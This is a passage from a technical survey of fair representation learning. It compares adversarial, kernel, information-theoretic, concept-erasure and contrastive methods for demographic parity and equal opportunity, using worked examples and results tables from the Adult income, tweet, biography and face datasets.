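update direction = ∇L_P − proj(∇L_P onto ∇L_A) − α∇L_A.

Here L_P is the prediction loss, L_A is the adversary's loss, and α is the weight on fairness. Training moves the model's weights in the direction opposite to this expression.

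A small artificial test shows the effect. The model receives a person's group r, which is 0 or 1, and a noisy measurement u that averages one unit higher in group 1. Ordinary training produces a score based on 0.7u + 0.7r. Training for demographic parity produces one based on 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6, which cancels the average difference between the groups. Leaving r out of the inputs would not have cancelled it, because u would still be higher on average in group 1.

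On the Adult data, Zhang and colleagues trained for equalized odds. Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%, and the error rates of men and women became nearly equal:

| Test result | Without adversary | With adversary |
|---|---|---|
| High-earning women identified | 325 of 590 (55.1%) | 327 of 590 (55.4%) |
| High-earning men identified | 2,062 of 3,256 (63.3%) | 1,840 of 3,256 (56.5%) |
| Other women wrongly predicted to earn over $50,000 | 120 of 4,831 (2.5%) | 313 of 4,831 (6.5%) |
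| Other men wrongly predicted to earn over $50,000 | 697 of 7,604 (9.2%) | 533 of 7,604 (7.0%) |

The equal opportunity gap fell from 8.2 percentage points to 1.1, almost entirely because the model did worse for men. It missed 222 more high-earning men and found two more high-earning women. Equal opportunity requires only equal true positive rates, and nothing in the adversary's objective favours raising the lower rate over reducing the higher one.

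Zhang and colleagues describe the method as "hard to get right and often touchy". In early runs, the model often ended up closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds. They fixed this by increasing α and reducing the step size throughout training.

Because this adversary does not take the encoding Z as input, training against it constrains only one classifier. Madras and colleagues show that the method is equivalent to adding the classifier's gap to the training loss, given a perfect adversary of this kind and a suitable loss. A data owner who gives the encoding to vendors needs an adversary that takes Z as input.

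### A score that bounds every classifier's gap

Madras and colleagues call their method LAFTR, after the paper's title. Its networks are the same four that Edwards and Storkey used, but the adversary's score is different. Let h(Z) be a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how strongly the adversary believes that a person belongs to group 1. Its error for that person is |h(Z) − A|. LAFTR averages the errors within each group before adding them up, so a small group counts as much as a large one. For demographic parity the score is

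L(h) = 1 − E[|h(Z) − A| given A = 0] − E[|h(Z) − A| given A = 1],

where E means the average. For equal opportunity, with Y = 1 as the favourable outcome (Madras and colleagues use Y = 0), the averages cover only people with that outcome:

L(h) = 1 − E[|h(Z) − A| given A = 0, Y = 1] − E[|h(Z) − A| given A = 1, Y = 1].

For equalized odds, the adversary receives Y as well as Z, and the score is 2 minus the sum of its average errors in the four combinations of group and outcome.

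The proof that these scores limit the unfairness of every classifier is short. In group 0 the error is h(Z), and in group 1 it is 1 − h(Z), so the equal opportunity score simplifies to

L(h) = E[h(Z) given A = 1, Y = 1] − E[h(Z) given A = 0, Y = 1].

The best possible adversary's score is at least as large as the equal opportunity gap of any classifier g on the encoding, including classifiers built later. If g's true positive rate is higher in group 1, the adversary h = g gets a score equal to g's gap. If the rate is higher in group 0, the adversary h = 1 − g gets that score. The best possible adversary scores at least as well as either of them.

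In the earlier example, 30% of creditworthy people had the value v in group 0 and w in group 1. The best adversary guesses group 1 when the value is w and group 0 otherwise. Its score is 0.3, the same as the gap of the classifier that accepted u and v, so no other classifier on that encoding can have a larger gap.

In the proof for equalized odds, the adversary either copies g or reverses it, and this choice is made separately for each outcome, so the adversary needs Y. In the balanced example above, people who would repay are encoded as "accept" more often in group 0, and people who would not repay more often in group 1. An adversary given the outcome can guess group 0 for an accepted repayer and group 1 for an accepted non-repayer, which scores 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, the sum of the two gaps. Without the outcome, it has to make the same guess for both and scores 0.

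The guarantee holds only for the best possible adversary. A real adversary is a network of limited size, trained for a limited time on a limited sample, so its score may be well below the largest gap that a classifier can reach. Edwards and Storkey, in their version of the bound for demographic parity, explicitly require the adversary to be the best in a family of models that includes the downstream classifier. The guarantee does not cover a vendor who uses a larger network. Even after successful training, an owner has to test how much information about the group remains.

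Madras and colleagues give a reason for preferring their score to the logarithmic one, which machine-learning researchers call cross-entropy. In an artificial population, 95% of people belong to group 0, and Z is a single digit:

| | Z = 0 | Z = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Group 1 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

An adversary trained with cross-entropy estimates a 3% chance of group 1 when Z = 0 and a 40% chance when Z = 1. Both are below one half, so it predicts group 0 in either case, which can appear to show no difference between the groups. But a classifier that accepts Z = 1 would accept 40% of group 1 and 3% of group 0. The best adversary's LAFTR score is 0.368, the difference between these acceptance rates.

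This example makes cross-entropy look worse than it is. The estimates of 3% and 40% differ before rounding, so training still pushes the encoder to hide the group to some extent. The main problem is the imbalance between the groups, and Beutel and colleagues' remedy also works here. If the two groups were weighted equally, an adversary trained with cross-entropy would put the chance of group 1 at 93% when Z = 1. Madras and colleagues say that their score can be hard to optimise and that other choices may be suitable.

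On the Adult data, they trained encoders with each of the three scores and a range of weights on fairness. They then froze each encoder and trained a new classifier on its encodings without regard to fairness, as an indifferent vendor would. When they required a small gap on a criterion, the encoder trained for that criterion generally gave the highest accuracy. At larger gaps the ranking was less consistent, which they attribute to unstable training. For demographic parity, their score did better than cross-entropy.

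Madras and colleagues' encoder received each person's sex as an input, so a lender could not use it without knowing an applicant's sex. They treat Y = 0 as favourable, so if they follow the usual coding of the Adult data, their equal opportunity curve compares men and women who earn $50,000 or less and is not comparable with Beutel and colleagues' results for high earners. In a further experiment, on medical records, they reused encodings for new prediction tasks.

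### Separate adversaries and class-specific layers

Zhao and colleagues train two adversaries, one on people with Y = 0 and one on people with Y = 1, instead of giving the outcome to a single adversary. Their method, CFair, is for equalized odds, but an owner who wants equal opportunity can drop the adversary for Y = 0. Each adversary is trained to minimise its balanced error, which is the sum of its error rates in groups 0 and 1.

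If the adversary outputs only 0 or 1, the balanced error equals 1 minus the LAFTR score, so LAFTR and CFair start from the same quantity. They differ in how they make it smooth enough for gradient-based training. LAFTR allows outputs between 0 and 1 and keeps the absolute error. CFair uses cross-entropy and weights each person by the inverse of their group's share. With these weights, an error about a woman among high earners in the Adult data would count almost six times as much as an error about a man.

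CFair also uses the balanced error for predicting Y, which gives the two outcomes equal weight however common they are. This change is separate from the adversary and helps to equalise overall error rates between groups, but it can lower accuracy when one outcome is much rarer.

Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2022), in *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, propose a compromise between a single adversary and a separate one for each outcome. In their view, a single adversary that receives Y as an extra input may make little use of it, while separate adversaries cannot share what they learn. Their adversary passes Z through one layer shared by everyone and another used only for people with the same outcome, then predicts the group from the sum of the two results. With 28 possible outcomes, it has one shared layer and 28 outcome-specific ones.

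### Results on tweets and biographies

Han and colleagues tested these designs on two text data sets. In the first, a classifier predicts whether a tweet is happy or sad, and the groups are tweets that resemble African American English and tweets that resemble Standard American English. In the second, it uses an online biography to predict which of 28 occupations a person has, and the four groups combine gender with whether the person lives in a wealthy country. Han and colleagues used existing language models to turn each text into numbers, and trained further layers on top.

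With no single favourable outcome, they extend equal opportunity to every class, which makes it the same as equalized odds. Their fairness score is 100 minus a combined gap in true positive rates. The combined gap adds up the differences for all groups, so it tends to be larger for the biographies, which have four. For each method they chose the fairest version that gave up no more than 5% of accuracy on a separate set of data. The table gives averages over five runs, with standard deviations:

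| Method | Tweets: accuracy | Tweets: fairness | Biographies: accuracy | Biographies: fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness training | 72.3 ± 0.5 | 61.2 ± 1.4 | 81.5 ± 0.2 | 55.5 ± 3.0 |
| Adversary without the outcome | 68.1 ± 10.1 | 92.9 ± 4.1 | 77.2 ± 3.0 | 62.0 ± 2.2 |
| Adversary with the outcome as an input | 67.9 ± 10.1 | 93.7 ± 3.9 | 77.6 ± 1.1 | 59.9 ± 2.7 |
| One adversary per outcome | 68.3 ± 10.3 | 95.3 ± 3.3 | 77.6 ± 3.3 | 65.5 ± 4.6 |
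| Class-specific layers | 70.3 ± 0.5 | 95.2 ± 1.2 | 77.6 ± 2.4 | 63.7 ± 2.6 |
| FairBatch (no adversary) | 74.2 ± 0.6 | 90.5 ± 1.4 | 80.6 ± 0.6 | 61.8 ± 2.0 |

Giving the adversary the outcome helped less than the theory might suggest. Adding it as an input made little difference on the tweets and seemed to make fairness slightly worse on the biographies. Using a separate adversary for each outcome and using class-specific layers both did better on average, but most of the differences were no larger than the variation between runs. On the biographies, separate adversaries scored higher than the new class-specific design.

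The clearest benefit of class-specific layers was stability on the tweets, where the standard deviation of accuracy fell from about 10 points to 0.5. A larger adversary without these layers did not match their fairness score, so extra size alone does not explain that score. But when Han and colleagues combined class-specific layers with several adversaries that have to use different information, and allowed a 10% loss of accuracy, accuracy on the tweets became unstable again, varying by 9.2 points.

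Han and colleagues also tried giving the rarer group more weight when training the adversary, and it did not help. This seems to contradict Beutel and colleagues, but they balanced the sample used to train both the adversary and the encoder's resistance to it, whereas Han and colleagues applied the weights only to the adversary.

FairBatch, the competitor in the last row, adjusts how often training samples each combination of group and outcome, based on how well the model is currently doing on that combination. It uses no adversary. It kept more accuracy than any single adversary on both data sets, but on the tweets its fairness score was lower than the adversaries' scores.

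Even simpler methods can compete. Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training*, included a fixed reweighting, in which each example counts in inverse proportion to how common its combination of group and outcome is. They used the same tweets, and biographies with gender alone as the group. Over ten runs, the results were as follows, with gaps in percentage points:

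| Method | Tweets: accuracy | Tweets: gap | Biographies: accuracy | Biographies: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness training | 72.1 ± 0.7 | 40.2 ± 1.2 | 82.2 ± 0.0 | 16.7 ± 0.5 |
| Three adversaries | 74.5 ± 0.7 | 30.6 ± 2.9 | 79.7 ± 1.0 | 16.8 ± 0.9 |
| Fixed reweighting | 76.2 ± 0.2 | 14.7 ± 0.9 | 76.2 ± 0.3 | 8.6 ± 0.5 |
| FairBatch | 75.8 ± 0.2 | 15.4 ± 3.1 | 81.8 ± 0.1 | 10.8 ± 1.0 |

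Reweighting has an advantage on the tweets because of how researchers prepared them. In the training data, 80% of the African American English tweets are happy and 80% of the others are sad, while the test data are evenly split. A model that learns to associate dialect with mood does badly on the test data, so removing the association, as reweighting does directly, improves both fairness and accuracy. On the biographies, where the imbalance is real, reweighting lowered accuracy by six points.

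The adversaries' poor results here may understate how well they can work. Han and colleagues tested the same system of several adversaries on the same tweets and got a gap of 5.3 points at 71.9% accuracy, compared with a gap of 30.6 points in Shen and colleagues' table. Much of the difference probably comes from how each team chose its settings. Shen and colleagues kept accuracy as close as possible to its best value, whereas Han and colleagues accepted some loss of accuracy in return for fairness. Shen and colleagues also acknowledge that later work got better results from adversaries by tuning them more. A single published result for adversarial training is therefore weak evidence of what the method can achieve, though the need for so much tuning is itself a drawback.

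### Comparisons since 2025

In recent papers, adversarial training mostly appears as a baseline. For example, *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (2026) compares a new penalty on error-rate gaps with five established methods, including gradient reversal.

*Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) compares adversarial training with its own method, which penalises a measure of distance between the groups, on the Adult data with sex as the group. Adversarial training had an accuracy of 81.6 ± 1.3% and a gap, measured conditionally on the outcome, of 14.2 ± 8.6 points. The paper's own method had an accuracy of 83.0 ± 0.5% and a conditional gap of 2.4 ± 1.2 points. A penalty for demographic parity alone cut the demographic parity gap to 1.3 points but left the conditional gap at 20.2 points. On biographies, *Fair Sufficient Representation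 Learning* (2025) reports a gap of 6.1 ± 0.8 points for a set of adversaries, with an accuracy of only 60.2 ± 0.6%.

These comparisons come from researchers proposing a rival method, who have less reason to tune the adversary well, but the large variation between runs matches what Edwards and Storkey, Zhang and colleagues, and Madras and colleagues reported about their own systems. An owner who can solve the same problem with a fixed penalty avoids that instability.

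In *KINDER*, Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) also object in principle to methods that rely on an adversary's failure, arguing that they define fairness by what one kind of model cannot detect. Their alternative converts the encoding into a large set of nonlinear features, finds the directions in which the groups' averages differ, and removes those directions. This method depends on the chosen features instead of an adversary, and its strongest guarantee also requires assumptions about how the group affects the encoding.

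Most of these replacements are designed for a different criterion, however. Mogharabin and colleagues use marginal alignment, which removes differences between whole groups without regard to the outcome. *Fair Sufficient Representation Learning* leaves conditional alignment to future work. Leteno, Perrot and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations*, prove that their measure of dependence can express either demographic parity or equal opportunity, but their training penalty does not condition on the outcome. An owner who wants an equal opportunity encoding would have to apply these methods only to people with Y = 1, much as Beutel and colleagues did with the adversary.

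## Training without an adversary

Instead of training an adversary, an owner can compute a fixed measure of how the groups' encodings differ in a sample and add it to the training loss:

L = prediction error + β × penalty.

Training then only has to reduce L, with no opposing network. The owner computes the penalty on everyone in the sample for demographic parity, but only on people with Y = 1 for equal opportunity. The prediction error covers everyone in both cases.

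That restriction leaves less data for the penalty. High-earning women make up about 3.6% of the Adult test data, so a random batch of 128 people contains about five of them, too few for a reliable comparison with high-earning men. The owner can fix this by computing the penalty on a separate batch of people with Y = 1, drawn in equal numbers from each group.

### Kernel distances between groups

A kernel is a function k(z, z′) that scores how similar two encodings are. The widely used Gaussian kernel gives 1 for identical encodings and close to 0 for distant ones. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the average similarity within groups to the average similarity between them:

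MMD² = average k within group 0 + average k within group 1 − 2 × average k between groups.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the average similarity of representations Z within each group with the average similarity between groups. It is 0 if both groups have the same distribution of Z, and with a Gaussian kernel it is 0 only then. Song and colleagues describe an early use by Louizos and colleagues (2015), who added the MMD to an autoencoder's training objective. They computed it between whole groups, which targets demographic parity; computing it only over people with Y = 1 targets equal opportunity.

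The earlier encoding with values r, s and t shows how the two penalties differ. Let k be 1 when two people have the same value and 0 otherwise. Over everyone, MMD² is 0.367 + 0.410 − 2 × 0.297 = 0.18, so a demographic parity penalty would push the encoder to change this encoding. Among people who would repay, MMD² is 0, so an equal opportunity penalty would not.

A classifier's gap can be large even when the MMD is small. Suppose every repayer has the encoding 0 in group 0 and 0.01 in group 1. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, MMD² is about 0.0001, but a classifier with a threshold of 0.005 separates the groups perfectly. The total variation distance, which bounds every classifier's gap, is 1. The owner therefore still has to test the finished encoding with classifiers, as they would after adversarial training.

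### Kernel dependence and a closed-form solution

An owner can measure the dependence between Z and A instead of comparing two distributions. This also works for more than two groups. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures whether people with similar encodings also tend to have similar values of A. For two groups coded 0 and 1, with shares p and 1 − p, HSIC equals p²(1 − p)² × MMD², so the same MMD gives a weaker penalty when one group is small. The factor p²(1 − p)² is 0.0625 for equal groups but 0.016 for the high earners in the Adult data, of whom 15% are women.

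Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti (2024), in *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them*, use a related measure, Dep, that allows an exact solution for part of the encoder. Their method, U-FaTE, which they built to estimate the best attainable trade-offs between accuracy and fairness, maximises

(1 − λ) × Dep(Z, Y) − λ × Dep(Z, A given Y = 1).

These methods compute the first term on all examples. For equal opportunity, they compute the second term only on examples with Y = 1. For demographic parity, the second term becomes Dep(Z, A) over all examples, and for equalized odds there is one dependence term for each outcome, computed on the examples with that outcome.

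Dep adds up the squared covariances between each coordinate of Z and a set of functions of the other variable. Each coordinate is a weighted sum of similarities between a person and the training examples, so the whole objective is quadratic in the weights w. With the scale of Z held fixed, the best weights solve

Bw = τCw,

where B is the outcome term minus the group term, C sets the scale, and τ is a number called an eigenvalue. Standard software finds the solutions directly, and those with the largest eigenvalues give the coordinates of Z.

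If Z equals the true outcome in the lending population, its covariance with the group is −0.075 over everyone, so the demographic parity version penalises it. Restricting the group term to people with Y = 1 reduces the penalty to 0, because Z is constant among them.

Only the last layer has this exact solution. Dehdashtian and colleagues alternate between solving for that layer and training the network beneath it by gradient descent. They offer no guarantee that the whole procedure converges or finds the best encoder.

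Dep is said to detect nonlinear dependence under mild assumptions. But its formula uses the coordinates of Z directly, so the group term is 0 whenever the groups have the same average encoding. Suppose all the people who repay in group 0 have the encoding 0.5, while half of those in group 1 have 0 and half have 1. The averages match, but a lender that accepts only applicants with encodings above 0.75 has a true positive rate of 0 in group 0 and 0.5 in group 1. HSIC with a Gaussian kernel would detect this difference.

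For a yes-or-no outcome, Dehdashtian and colleagues also use an encoding with a single coordinate. That may be enough to predict the outcome, but it leaves little information for other downstream tasks.

### Linear concept erasure

Some methods edit an existing encoding without retraining the encoder. Belrose and colleagues introduced one of them, LEACE, in 2023. It removes the linear relationship between the encoding and a concept, such as the group, while changing the encoding as little as possible on average. For two groups, let d be the difference between their average encodings, m the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix of Z. The edited encoding is

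Z′ = Z − d × [dᵀΣ⁻¹(Z − m)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d].

Each person's encoding moves along the direction d so that the two groups have equal averages. No linear model trained on the shifted encodings Z′ can then predict the group with a lower standard training loss than a constant guess.

LEACE is a demographic parity method because it compares whole groups. For equal opportunity, an owner could instead calculate d, m and Σ only from people with Y = 1. The owner would still apply the formula to everyone, because new applicants' outcomes are unknown.

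In the lending population, suppose the first coordinate of Z averages 2 for repayers and 0 for others in both groups. The second averages 0 in group 0 and 1 in group 1, regardless of repayment. The average encodings are then (1.2, 0) for group 0 and (0.6, 1) for group 1, so d is (−0.6, 1). Erasing along d changes the first coordinate, which predicts repayment. If d is computed among repayers alone, it is (0, 1), and erasing along it leaves the first coordinate unchanged.

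Like Dep, this method equalises only averages, so the lender with a threshold of 0.75 could still have unequal true positive rates. *Fair Sufficient Representation Learning* tested two other linear methods on the biographies, with gender as the group. INLP, which repeatedly removes the directions that best predict the group, reduced the gap in true positive rates from 16.3 to 7.9 points, but accuracy fell from 81.1% to 74.3%. SUP, which subtracts a linear summary of the group, lowered accuracy only to 79.3% but left a gap of 15.7 points. Both methods target the group across all occupations together, which may partly explain why some of the gap within occupations remained.

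### Limits on mutual information

Song and colleagues make fairness a limit instead of a weighted penalty. They maximise the information that Z retains about X beyond what the group reveals, subject to

I(Z; A) < ε for demographic parity, or I(Z; A given Y = 1) < ε for equal opportunity.

Here I is mutual information, measured in nats (the unit for natural logarithms). With equal-sized groups, the encoding with values r, s and t has an I(Z; A) of 0.068 nats and an I(Z; A given Y = 1) of 0. The earlier encoding that accepted half of each group shows the reverse, with 0 overall and 0.048 nats among repayers.

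Pinsker's inequality implies that no classifier's gap can exceed √(2I) if the groups are equally large among the people compared. For I = 0.068 nats, this bound is 0.37, close to the true maximum of 0.35. A limit of ε = 0.1 nats is looser than it sounds, because it guarantees only that gaps stay below 0.45.

Mutual information is hard to compute for a neural encoder, so Song and colleagues use upper bounds. Their encoder adds randomness, producing a distribution q(Z | X, A) for each person. The simpler bound is

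I(Z; A) ≤ average of KL(q(Z | X, A) ‖ p(Z)),

where p is a fixed reference distribution and KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It holds because Z cannot contain more information about the group than about the person as a whole. The same argument works among people with Y = 1 if the average covers only them.

This bound needs no adversary, but it also limits how much useful information Z can hold. Song and colleagues therefore add a tighter bound based on how well Z predicts A. The network they train to make that prediction is an adversary, so the guarantee has the same weakness as LAFTR's. Their equal opportunity version also uses this adversary, so their method as published is only partly free of adversaries.

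This approach mainly reduces tuning, because the owner chooses ε and training increases the weight on any limit that the encoder exceeds. One run replaced a search over 25 combinations of weights and produced more informative encodings. On the Adult data, a single encoding with limits for all three criteria had a demographic parity gap of 0.057 and an equal opportunity gap of 0.026. The LAFTR encoders for demographic parity and equal opportunity each did slightly better on their own criterion, but the equal opportunity encoder had a demographic parity gap of 0.098. This comparison is rough because the two methods used different classifiers.

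### An information-geometric design

Zamani, Özgür and Skoglund (2025), in *An Information Geometric Approach to Fairness with Equalized Odds Constraint*, require I(Z; A given Y) to be exactly zero. They maximise I(Z; Y) while limiting both the information that Z keeps about X and how much any value of Z can reveal about the group. For the second limit, they write the group probabilities as a small shift from their overall values:

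P(A | Z = z) = P(A) + ε × J_z,

where J_z is the direction of the shift and has limited length. When ε is small, mutual information is approximately proportional to a squared length, and the design problem becomes one of finding the direction that a certain matrix stretches most. Linear algebra gives that direction through the matrix's largest singular value, σ. The resulting encoding has two equally likely values, which shift the group probabilities in opposite directions. If the limit on information about X does not bind,

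I(Z; Y) ≈ ½ε²σ².

In their example, X, Y and A each have two values and σ is 3.2. They vary ε from 0.005 to 0.05 and find that the approximation is close to the exact optimum when ε is small. But at ε = 0.05 the formula gives 0.0128 nats, more than the 0.0095 nats X contains about the outcome, so no encoding of X could reach that value. The conditions of their theorem hold here only for ε below about 0.0125.

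Their assumption that X and A are related only through Y is a bigger limitation. It means that X reveals nothing about the group among people with the same outcome. Every encoding of X, including X itself, then satisfies equalized odds, so the fairness constraint has no effect. The limit on P(A | Z = z) does have an effect, but it restricts what Z reveals about the group overall, so it works as an approximate demographic parity constraint. An owner's data usually do reveal the group among repayers, and in that case the owner cannot rely on this design.

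### Contrastive losses

Contrastive training gives some pairs of people similar encodings and others dissimilar ones. Its effect on fairness depends on which pairs the owner chooses.

For demographic parity, the owner can restrict comparisons to people in the same group. *Conditional Contrastive Learning for Improving Fairness in Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) does this without outcome labels, and *An Attention-based Framework for Fair Contrastive Learning* (2024) builds on it. The encoder has to match two altered versions of the same example, such as two crops of a photograph, and distinguish them from other examples in the same group. Because all these examples share a group, encoding the group does not help with the task, but the training does not directly penalise it either.

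Park, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Contrastive Learning for Facial Attribute Classification*, use outcomes as well. Ordinary supervised contrastive training brings together everyone with the same outcome and separates them from everyone else. If most people with the other outcome belong to the other group, encoding the group makes this easier. Park and colleagues therefore separate each person only from people of the same group with the other outcome. For a person i and someone j with the same outcome, the loss is

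−log [exp(zᵢ·zⱼ/τ) / Σₙ exp(zᵢ·zₙ/τ)],

where n runs over people in i's group with the other outcome and τ controls how sharply the loss reacts to similarity. Encoding the group would now make i more similar to the people in the denominator and less similar to any j from the other group, which would increase the loss. A further version, FSCL+, gives each combination of group and outcome equal weight.

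They tested this on about 200,000 celebrity photographs, predicting whether annotators had labelled a face attractive. The table shows averages over three runs, with gaps in percentage points averaged over both outcomes, as equalized odds requires:

| Method | Sex: accuracy | Sex: gap | Age: accuracy | Age: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness training | 79.6 | 27.8 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| Adversary with gradient reversal | 77.2 | 24.9 | 74.6 | 14.7 |
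| MFD (based on MMD) | 78.0 | 7.4 | 80.0 | 14.9 |
| Ordinary supervised contrastive | 80.5 | 30.5 | 80.1 | 21.7 |
| FSCL | 79.1 | 11.5 | 79.1 | 13.0 |
| FSCL+ | 79.1 | 6.5 | 79.1 | 12.4 |

FSCL+ had the smallest gaps, though MFD's gap for sex was close and its accuracy for age was slightly higher. Adding an adversary to FSCL+ increased the gap for sex from 6.5 to 9.0 points. This comparison probably understates how well adversaries can work, because the table measures equalized odds, but this adversary predicted the group without using the outcome and so trained for demographic parity.

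FSCL+ also worked with incomplete group labels. When only 5% of the photographs had group labels and a classifier guessed the rest, the gap for sex was 18.8 points. The gap was 21.0 points for ordinary contrastive training plus an adversary, which used group labels for every photograph.

Chi, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Supervised Contrastive Learning for Fair Text Classification*, explain why such losses can work. Let Z′ be the encoding of an altered copy of the same text. If Z′ and the outcome almost determine Z, then approximately

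I(Z; A given Y) = I(Z; Z′ given Y) − I(Z; Z′ given A and Y).

One of their losses brings together texts with the same outcome, to reduce the first term on the right. The other distinguishes between texts that share both outcome and group, to increase the second term. Chi and colleagues report that their method had the best balance of performance and equalized odds among the methods they tested, and that its results were stable across settings. For equal opportunity, an owner could apply the fairness losses only to examples with Y = 1.

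*FairContrast* (Tayebi, Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues, 2025) aims more directly at equal opportunity. In income data, it pairs each high-earning man with a randomly chosen high-earning woman, and everyone else with someone of the same sex and income class. Only high earners, who have the favourable outcome, are therefore paired across sexes. The paper reports less bias than existing contrastive methods for tabular data, but the two leading examples it discusses, VIME and SCARF, do not address fairness.

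Their theoretical argument contains a sign error. They first show that, under their assumptions, training maximises

I(Z; Y) + (1 − π) × I(Z; A given Y),

where π is the share of pairs that cross groups. The theorem that follows changes the plus to a minus and concludes that training penalises information about the group. With the correct sign, pairs within a group reward such information, and pairs across groups only reduce the reward. More pairs across groups should still help, but the loss does not contain the penalty that the theorem describes.

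### Independence in the prediction and in the encoding

*Enforcing Conditional Independence for Fair Representation Learning and Causal Image Generation* (Hwa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compares a constraint on the prediction with the same constraint on the encoding. The method replaces each person's encoding with one drawn at random from people in the same batch with the same outcome, which breaks any remaining link with the group. It then trains two networks to tell the original data from the reshuffled data. One receives the encoding and the outcome, and the other also receives the group. If the group gives the second network no advantage, the encoding is independent of the group given the outcome. Both networks train against the encoder, so the method still uses adversaries, but in a different way.

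An owner would reshuffle encodings only among people with Y = 1 for equal opportunity, and among everyone for demographic parity.

The first test used artificial images with two useful features, one of them protected. A classifier could reach 94% accuracy with both features but at most 83% with the permitted one. The last column gives the squared distance correlation between the learned features and the protected one, for which 0 means independence:

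| Method | Accuracy | Dependence on protected feature |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 94% | 0.432 |
| Penalty on error-rate gaps | 80% | 0.382 |
| Constraint on the prediction | 87% | 0.298 |
| Constraint on the encoding | 84% | 0.055 |

In the second test, the model predicted sex from 1,270 photographs of faces, with six skin types as the groups. Constraining the encoding reduced the gap in true positive rates from 11.5 ± 1.1 to 5.0 ± 2.5 points and raised accuracy from 93.0% to 96.6%. Constraining only the prediction left a gap of 9.9 ± 6.0 points. An existing adversarial method, BR-Net, had a gap of 5.3 ± 1.2 points at 94.8% accuracy, so the difference in gap between it and the new method is within the variation between runs.

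### Continuous outcomes

Equal opportunity is defined in terms of a favourable outcome, Y = 1. If the outcome is continuous, such as the share of a loan that a borrower repays, the owner has to choose a cut-off for Y = 1 and can then use any of the restricted penalties. The criterion then treats all outcomes above the cut-off the same.

Demographic parity penalties do not use Y, so they work with any kind of outcome. *Fair Sufficient Representation Learning* also allows a continuous outcome in the part of the loss that keeps Z useful. It measures dependence with distance covariance, which is 0 exactly when two variables are independent. Training maximises

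α × dCov(Z, Y) − (1 − α) × dCov(Z, A),

with a further term that keeps the distribution of Z close to a standard bell curve. An owner could compute the second term only on people above a cut-off.

Conditioning on the exact value of a continuous outcome is harder because few people share any one value. Conditional independence is difficult to test for the same reason. Dehdashtian et al. define their conditional measure only for outcomes that are not continuous, and the contrastive methods of Park et al., Chi et al., and Tayebi et al. choose pairs by outcome class. Song et al.'s tighter bound is more flexible because their adversary can take a continuous outcome as an input.

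### Stability and cost in direct comparisons

Dehdashtian and colleagues ran several methods on the same tasks. In one, the model predicted sex from photographs of faces, with seven racial groups. They trained each method separately for each criterion, with these results (accuracy in per cent, gaps in percentage points):

| Method | Equal opportunity: accuracy | Equal opportunity: gap | Demographic parity: accuracy | Demographic parity: gap |
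|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARL (adversary) | 93.4 | 1.3 | 92.5 | 6.1 |
| OptNet-ARL (adversary with an exact solution) | 92.9 | 1.7 | 93.3 | 5.8 |
| FairHSIC (HSIC penalty) | 91.0 | 1.3 | 91.4 | 5.9 |
| U-FaTE (Dep) | 96.2 | 0.3 | 94.4 | 3.1 |

The HSIC penalty achieved the same equal opportunity gap as the ordinary adversary but was 2.4 points less accurate. U-FaTE's lead is hard to interpret because Dehdashtian and colleagues, who wanted to know what was attainable, estimated its results without holding back any test data. Its results on new people will probably be worse.

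On two other data sets, adversarial training gave the most variable results over five runs but could reach every level of fairness. An earlier closed-form method, K-T_Opt, was the most stable, but it could not reach every level and supports only demographic parity. FairHSIC and OptNet-ARL were usually close to the best accuracy but also could not reach every level. A stable method may therefore not work for an owner who needs a very small gap.

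*Fair Sufficient Representation Learning* found similar problems with adversaries in tests of demographic parity averaged over ten runs. On the Adult data, changing the fairness weight in LAFTR had little effect, and on medical records LAFTR's accuracy fell sharply. FCRL, a contrastive method, often produced encodings with the same parity gap but different accuracy. Distance covariance gave a smoother trade-off between accuracy and parity, and higher accuracy at the same gap.

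Kernel and contrastive penalties compare pairs of people, so the computation they require grows with the square of the batch size. Dehdashtian and colleagues limit this computation by approximating the kernel with 1,000 random features. Chi and colleagues tried batches of 32 to 256 texts and needed a special technique to fit the larger ones into memory.

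## What each constraint costs in accuracy

A fairness constraint lowers accuracy when the most accurate predictions available would violate it. With demographic parity, this happens mainly because base rates differ between the groups, and with equal opportunity, mainly because the data predict the outcome better in one group than in the other. The reductions in accuracy below are mostly measured by the sum of the two groups' error rates, which is twice the overall error rate when the groups are the same size.

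### The lower bound for demographic parity

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that any classifier that satisfies demographic parity has

Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ |p₀ − p₁|,

where Errₐ is the share of group a that the classifier gets wrong and pₐ is the group's base rate. In the lending population, with base rates of 0.6 and 0.3, the two error rates sum to at least 0.30. More data or a better encoder cannot lower this limit.

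The proof needs only the common acceptance rate, q. If 60% of a group would repay and the lender accepts 50%, it must refuse at least 10% of the group wrongly. In general, a group's error rate is at least |pₐ − q|. Adding the two groups gives

Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ |p₀ − q| + |q − p₁| ≥ |p₀ − p₁|,

because going from p₀ to p₁ by way of q cannot be shorter than going directly. Marginal alignment gives every classifier on Z a common acceptance rate, so the bound applies to all of them.

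An encoder with access to everyone's outcome can reach the bound. In the earlier example, with an acceptance rate of 0.5, the lender wrongly refused 100 of the 1,000 people in group 0 and wrongly accepted 200 of the 1,000 in group 1, so the two error rates summed to exactly 0.30. Any acceptance rate from 0.3 to 0.6 gives the same sum but splits the errors differently. At 0.6, all the errors are 300 bad loans in group 1, and at 0.3 they are all refusals of 300 creditworthy people in group 0. At least one group always has an error rate of 0.15 or more.

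This loss of accuracy can be hard to see in the overall error rate if one group is small. Suppose only 10% of applicants belong to group 1 and the lender accepts 60% of each group. Its overall error rate can be as low as 3%, even though it is wrong about 30% of group 1.

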